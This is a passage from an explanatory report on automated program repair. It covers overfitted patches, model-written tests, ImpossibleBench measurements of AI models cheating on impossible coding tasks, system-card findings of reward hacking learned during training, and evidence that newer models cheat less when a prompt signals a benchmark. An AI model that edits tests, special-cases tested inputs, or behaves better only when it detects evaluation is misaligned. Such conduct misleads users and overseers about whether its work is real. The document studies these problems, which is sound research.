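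Ahmed and colleagues withheld the generated test from the model, telling it only whether its patch had passed. For Claude, the loop added 18 passing patches, 13 of which failed the hidden tests. When they also withheld extra debugging information, the loop added 14 passing patches, eight of which failed. The groups are too small to rank the three setups, but many patches still overfit when the model couldn't see the generated test.

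Better tests made a larger difference. When the loop used the developers' tests for the issue, only 13 of the 223 Claude patches that passed them (5.8%) broke an existing feature, as did 22 of the 194 GPT-4o patches that passed (11.3%). But because the repair process used these tests, only the tests of existing features could still reveal a mistake.

These failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and its current model, Claude Fable 5.2, dates from November 9, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

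### How well model-written tests judge patches

A system can also use tests written by a model to filter finished patches. One experiment tried this with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for writing tests that reproduce reported bugs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* gives the filter's precision as 47.8% and its recall as 20%. Fewer than half of the patches it kept passed the benchmark's own tests, and it rejected four out of five patches that would have passed.

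In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on the 619-task benchmark mentioned earlier. They ran each model's tests on the buggy program, the reference fix, and an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task.

| Model | Tasks where the tests failed on the bug and passed on the reference fix | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
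|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |

The last column sets a very high standard. A set of tests that classified each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 134 right on only about a quarter of tasks. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks that were easy for most systems. The differences between the three models in this column are not statistically significant.

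The acceptance rates matter more for repair. GPT-5.6-sol's tests were the best at rejecting wrong patches, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. A filter that uses such tests discards correct patches, and a revision loop sends them back for more changes, as happened to the two working patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke.

For one task, GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that accepted a wrong patch and rejected a correct one. The bug stopped the web server Caddy from starting if a setting listed more than one network address. The test failed on the buggy code and passed with the reference fix. It accepted the wrong patch because it didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it rejected the correct patch because it required an error message when the setting was empty. The issue didn't mention either point, and a reader could reasonably disagree with the official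 tests about the order.

Models can learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained an open model on examples of test writing, chosen by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The training roughly tripled the share of tasks on which the model's tests judged every patch correctly, and it also improved the model's own repairs on three benchmarks. They also increased the amount of training data, so better selection probably accounts for only part of the gain.

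### Tests that contradict the task

A patch that overfits its test may be an honest mistake. To measure deliberate cheating, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing benchmarks so that no program could both follow the task description and pass.

Suppose a function should double its input. A "one-off" change makes the test for 2 expect 5 instead of 4. A "conflicting" change keeps the original test and adds another that expects 5, so the same input needs two different answers. Zhong and colleagues told the model to give the task description priority, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. They therefore counted every pass as cheating.

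The researchers made 349 impossible tasks of each type from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each type from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They used a language model to alter the tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered tests that the original fix or the unchanged program could pass.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote code that special-cased the tested inputs or otherwise passed the tests without doing the task.

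The conflicting tasks give the clearer evidence. Bug reports are often vague, so a model could take a single altered answer as a clarification of what the user wants. That explanation doesn't work when two tests contradict each other.

These percentages measure how often models cheat when they can't pass the tests honestly and the right response is to give up. They don't estimate how often models cheat in normal use, where an honest solution usually exists. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the cheating.

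### Instructions, access and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues also tested several remedies, including stricter prompts. On conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. The strictest prompt lowered o3's rate from more than 85% to 33%. Stricter prompts helped much less on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

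Letting models end the task by asking for human help worked better for OpenAI's models. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly. The earlier setup required a model to keep working after each failure, which may have encouraged it to find some way to pass. Averaged over all the models, allowing repeated submissions raised the success rate on solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

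Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks, presumably because tests contain information about what the program should do. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored most of the lost performance. It also stopped Claude models from editing the tests, their most common way of cheating, but it did not prevent special-casing.

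The researchers also had two Claude models read records of the work and flag cheating. The Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some of the missed patches came with a plausible excuse, such as keeping the program compatible with older versions, which a human reviewer might well have accepted too. It is unclear whether the model that wrote the patch had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

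### Special-casing learned in training

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model released in 2025, describes how the model behaved in the company's evaluations. According to the card, the model sometimes returned the expected test values directly instead of writing a general solution, or changed the tests to match its output. This usually happened after several attempts at a general solution had failed, though the card doesn't give a rate.

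Anthropic traced the behavior to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and rewarded behavior becomes more likely. If passing the tests earns the reward, special-casing them can earn it too. The problem was rare in normal use, so it went unnoticed in user testing, but automated checks of the training records revealed it. Anthropic made it less frequent before release by changing the training, and advised users to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected edits to test files.

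Reinforcement learning selects for passing tests, as GenProg did, but its effects last longer. GenProg discarded its population after each repair, so a variant that had deleted a trusted answer file had no influence on the next bug. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so a shortcut it rewards on one task can turn up on others.

The shortcuts also arise differently. GenProg deleted the answer file through a blind edit, but a language model can use the fact that a piece of code is a test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often labeled its special cases with a comment naming the test they were for. It can therefore exploit a weak test on the first try, whereas a blind search may need thousands of variants to stumble on the same weakness. (An evolutionary search that uses a language model to propose its mutations could do both.)

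Later system cards include rates of cheating, but no single measure appears in all of them. Several cover coding tasks that are impossible to complete without cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave incorrect figures for these tasks, and the company corrected the figures about three months later. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's card from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of such tasks, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

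Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports how often cheating earned a reward during training. In a large group of coding tasks, it did so in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. But a judge model flagged attempted cheating in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, depending on the model, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

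Most flagged attempts earned no reward, so the low reward rate may be due as much to better-protected tests as to a more honest model. Anthropic also warns that some flagged attempts may be harmless in context. The measure covers attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, so it could miss a model that special-cases tests it was allowed to read.

Cheating can still be common where the training tasks are easier to exploit. Anthropic found that about half of its graphical computer-use tasks either rewarded cheating or made it possible. Related behavior then appeared in about 15% of attempts on new tasks of this kind. This is good evidence that models carry rewarded shortcuts over to new tasks, although these tasks don't use ordinary test suites. Anthropic had checked the tasks with older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of the loopholes. It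 has removed the affected tasks from future training until it can fix them. In a later statement about security incidents, the company wrote that reducing this kind of cheating gets harder as models advance.

### Models that behave differently when tested

The newest models seem to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of tempting shortcuts and found an average cheating rate of about 10%, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

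But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 behaved differently when one added line in the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

This is one artificial task from a few days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they fit Anthropic's own measurements. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit conversations, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction. The audits also cover many situations besides coding.

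If a model cheats less when it detects a test, tests will underestimate how often it cheats. Charles Ofria had the same problem with his self-copying programs until he measured them during the main experiment instead of in a separate test. The equivalent for coding models would be to check samples of the code they write in everyday use.

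## Developers who review and deploy generated patches

An overfitted patch does no damage until someone installs it. If a developer reads the patch first, the damage depends on whether they notice the fault. If nobody notices, it depends on how much the program's users need the behavior the patch broke.

### Patches that are easy to read but wrong

An early worry about GenProg was that programmers would struggle to maintain code that a machine had changed. Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012), in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, tested this on 157 students and online workers. Each participant read 23 50-line extracts of C code and answered a question about each, such as what value a variable has on a certain line. The researchers excluded participants who scored far below the average student, which left 102.

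Some extracts contained the original bug. Others contained a GenProg patch, a lasting fix by the project's developers, or a fix that the developers later withdrew. Some of the GenProg patches also had an automatically written comment describing the change. People took 20.9% longer to answer correctly about the developers' lasting fixes than about the buggy code, but 10.6% less time with the commented GenProg patches than with the buggy code. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of patch.

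The added comments seem to have mattered a lot, since without them GenProg's patches were slightly harder to maintain than the developers' fixes. The developers' fixes had only the programmers' own notes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of GenProg's patches from the effect of the added comments.

Qi and colleagues raised the more basic objection that the patches were wrong. Fry and colleagues had set correctness aside and relied on the patches passing their tests. Their 18 GenProg patches, each for a different defect, came from the 2012 experiment in which only two defects had a correct patch, so at least 16 of the 18 must have been wrong. Qi and colleagues added that the result is less surprising if most of the patches just delete code, and they questioned the value of a readability study that did not expose such obvious faults.

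However, the study is weak evidence that programmers overlook wrong patches, because its questions were about what the code did, not what it should do. A participant could answer every question correctly without any reason to look for a fault.

One of the study's examples shows that readability is a poor guide to correctness. A PHP function that compares two pieces of text treated "abc" and "abcde" as equal because it stopped at the end of the shorter one. The developers removed the three lines that caused this. GenProg instead changed a different function, which trims characters such as spaces from the end of a text. Fry and colleagues describe the two patches as functionally equivalent because both passed the test for the bug and 8,471 others.

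But in the code they print, GenProg's version always removes exactly one character from the end, whatever it is, so "abc" would become "ab". The patch probably passed because the PHP harness was faulty. The added comment describes the change accurately, and participants answered questions about this version more accurately than about the original code. However, developers can't tell from a comment generated from the code whether the change is wanted.

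### How suggestions affect debugging

Later experiments asked people to fix bugs themselves, with a generated patch as a hint. *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids*, a 2014 study by Tao, Kim and colleagues, gave 95 graduate students, software engineers and online workers five real Java bugs to fix. For each bug, a participant saw either the name of the faulty method or one of two patches, both of which reportedly passed all the tests. In an earlier survey, 85 developers and students had ranked one patch as more acceptable than the other.

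Participants who had only the method's name submitted correct fixes 48% of the time. The share rose to 71% with the better-rated patch and fell to 33% with the worse one. After allowing for differences between bugs and participants, the rise was statistically significant but the fall was not. Neither kind of patch had a significant effect on how long people took. The better patch helped most on the hardest bug, where 70% of the people who had that patch submitted a correct fix and nobody else did.

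The better-rated patches were not always correct. One of the five bugs was the Commons Math bug in which a product of zero wrongly causes an exception. Its better-rated patch replaced the condition "the product is at least zero" with the equivalent "the product is above zero, or at least zero", so anyone who copied it would have left the bug in place.

Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun (2024), in *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?*, compared correct and overfitted patches directly. Their 40 participants were students with a median of six years' programming experience. Each participant worked on four bugs, drawn from nine in Defects4J, with about 30 minutes per bug. For one bug they had only the tests, and for the other three they also had a suggested patch from either the project's developers or one of three repair tools. All three suggested patches passed the tests, but one was overfitted.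 The researchers warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee a fix, but did not tell them which patches were correct.

| Suggestion | Submitted a correct patch | Submitted an overfitted patch | Submitted a patch that failed a test | Submitted nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Overfitted, from a tool | 8 | 27 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct, from a tool | 44 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
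| Correct, from the developers | 39 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

(Nine sessions appear in both of the last two rows, because for one bug the tool and the developers had written the same patch.)

Eladawy and colleagues estimate that a correct suggestion from a tool multiplied the odds of a correct fix by about 140, while an overfitted one reduced them by 65%. The second estimate is less certain and falls just short of statistical significance. They conclude that correct suggestions help far more than overfitted ones hurt.

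That is true if the goal is to get as many correct fixes as possible. But overfitted suggestions also led people to submit wrong patches when they might otherwise have submitted nothing. The next table uses the experiment's rates to estimate results for a tool that makes one suggestion per bug.

| Share of suggestions that are correct | Sessions ending in a correct patch | Sessions ending in an overfitted patch |
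|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 38% | 15% |
| 25% | 39% | 51% |
| 50% | 59% | 34% |
| 80% | 82% | 14% |

Developers would produce more correct fixes with the tool than without it if just under a quarter of its suggestions were correct, but they would also submit more overfitted patches unless nearly four fifths were correct. A team that can easily undo a bad fix might accept that trade-off if half the suggestions were correct, but a team working on security software probably shouldn't.

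Some participants were suspicious of the overfitted suggestions, and one wrote that a suggestion was "treating symptoms rather than disease". Participants rated these suggestions 6.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.8 for the correct ones from tools. They often submitted the overfitted patch anyway. In 30 of the 40 sessions with an overfitted suggestion, the participant's explanation showed no real understanding of the bug, compared with 27 of 89 sessions with a correct one.

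More experienced participants were no better at spotting bad suggestions, but all of them were students working on unfamiliar code with a time limit. Someone who will have to maintain the code may take more care.

These results also matter for the random-selection baseline that Williams and colleagues used to judge assessment tools, which assumes that developers will recognize a correct patch when they read it. Eladawy and colleagues cite an experiment by José Pablo Cambronero and others in which half the participants received five patches that all passed the tests, but only one was correct. These participants fixed no more bugs than the others and were no faster.

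### Patches that engineers must approve

Companies that use automated repair have usually left the final decision to a person. At Facebook, a testing tool called Sapienz looks for faults in Android apps, and SapFix generates and tests patches for those faults. *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* explains that engineers must confirm each fix before the company deploys it.

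Eladawy and colleagues report that developers judged 48% of SapFix's patches correct and then changed half of those by hand, so only about a quarter of the patches were good enough to use unchanged. With Getafix, another Facebook tool, the share of patches identical to the human fix ranged from 12% to 91%, depending on the kind of bug. Bloomberg, the financial data company, also gives its developers generated patches as suggestions, but Eladawy and colleagues report no acceptance rate there.

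The 48% measures how often reviewers were satisfied, which doesn't establish that the patches were correct. If Facebook's engineers miss faults as the students did, some of the patches they accepted were overfitted. It is also hard to tell how much the patches themselves helped because, as Eladawy and colleagues point out, these tools may speed up repairs simply by drawing attention to particular bugs.

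Le Goues and colleagues write that industrial developers used to have little patience with false alarms, but that those they have spoken to recently seem willing to correct slightly wrong code from tools like ChatGPT. This impression comes only from conversations, but if it is right, reviewers will see more wrong patches, and Le Goues and colleagues expect training in how to judge them to become more important.

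### Whether maintainers would merge patches that pass

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its code, and they may reject a patch that works. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. It hired four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without being told whether a person or a model had written each one.

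The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original developers' fixes, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only about 68%. Some inconsistency is normal, since reviewers who label patches for research also disagree about some of them. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by dividing each model's score by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted for 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

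After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower on average than they did on the benchmark's tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

That does not mean half of the patches were overfitted. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, such as:

- The patch does not resolve the issue or has bugs.
- It breaks other code.
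- Its quality is poor, for example because it is too long or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two reasons concern wrong behavior. METR found that each reason's importance varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed but did not work. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had failed the tests now passed and were rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

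The audits of SWE-bench also suggest that many of the rejections were about quality. Wang and colleagues' estimates of the share of passing patches that were wrong range from 11% to about 31%, well below half. They studied different agents and more projects, so the comparison is rough.

Some patches were rejected over more than small details. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% ready to merge. About 85% of the developers' own fixes met this standard, but the models' scores were again only about half their test scores.

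The models had one attempt at each task and could not respond to a review, as a human contributor normally can. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. Such instructions might teach a model a project's conventions, but they would not make a weak test reject a patch that breaks other code. The newest model METR tested was also more than a year old by December 2026, so the figure of one half may not apply to current models.

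### When nobody reviews the patch

GenProg's developers also considered a server that repairs itself. In an experiment that Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, in *GenProg*, describe, the system works as follows:

1. A detector flags a suspicious web request, and the server pauses.
2. The request becomes the failing test, and the program's ordinary tests become the passing ones.
3. GenProg searches for a patch that passes them all.
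4. The system installs the patch without waiting for a person.

This experiment produced the PHP patch that closed a security hole but disabled single-character text replacements. To find out why the patch had not significantly affected the replayed requests, the researchers looked at the code of the university's room-booking system, which used the replacement function in 28 places. Eleven of these replaced longer strings and still worked. Many of the others rarely ran, or replaced a character that was often absent from the text, such as an underscore. A few made user input safe to pass to the database, but the system had a second safeguard that did the same job.

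The patch is still overfitted, because it removed behavior that PHP's developers intended. But it did almost no harm to this system's users, and the alternatives were to leave the server open to attack or shut it down. Deleting a feature is therefore not always a failure, if "failure" means harm to users.

The same patch could be dangerous in an application that lacks the second safeguard and relies on single-character replacement to keep malicious commands out of its database. There, the patch would close one security hole but open another. The researchers also sent 100,000 randomly generated requests to each patched server and found no new failures, but such requests would probably not reveal a missing safeguard in someone else's application.

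An automatic system may also patch a program that has no bug. The researchers tested this with three harmless requests that the detector had rated unusually suspicious. GenProg found no patch for one of them. For another, its patch garbled an error response. For the third, its patch removed an instruction that tells browsers not to store a page, but most browsers would have behaved as before because another part of the response still marked the page as expired.

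Replaying ordinary traffic is a good way to find out whether regular users will miss a feature, but it is unlikely to reveal whether a deleted check was needed for security, because ordinary requests seldom trigger such checks. Replaying a day of normal images would probably not have exposed the libtiff patch that removed the overflow check.
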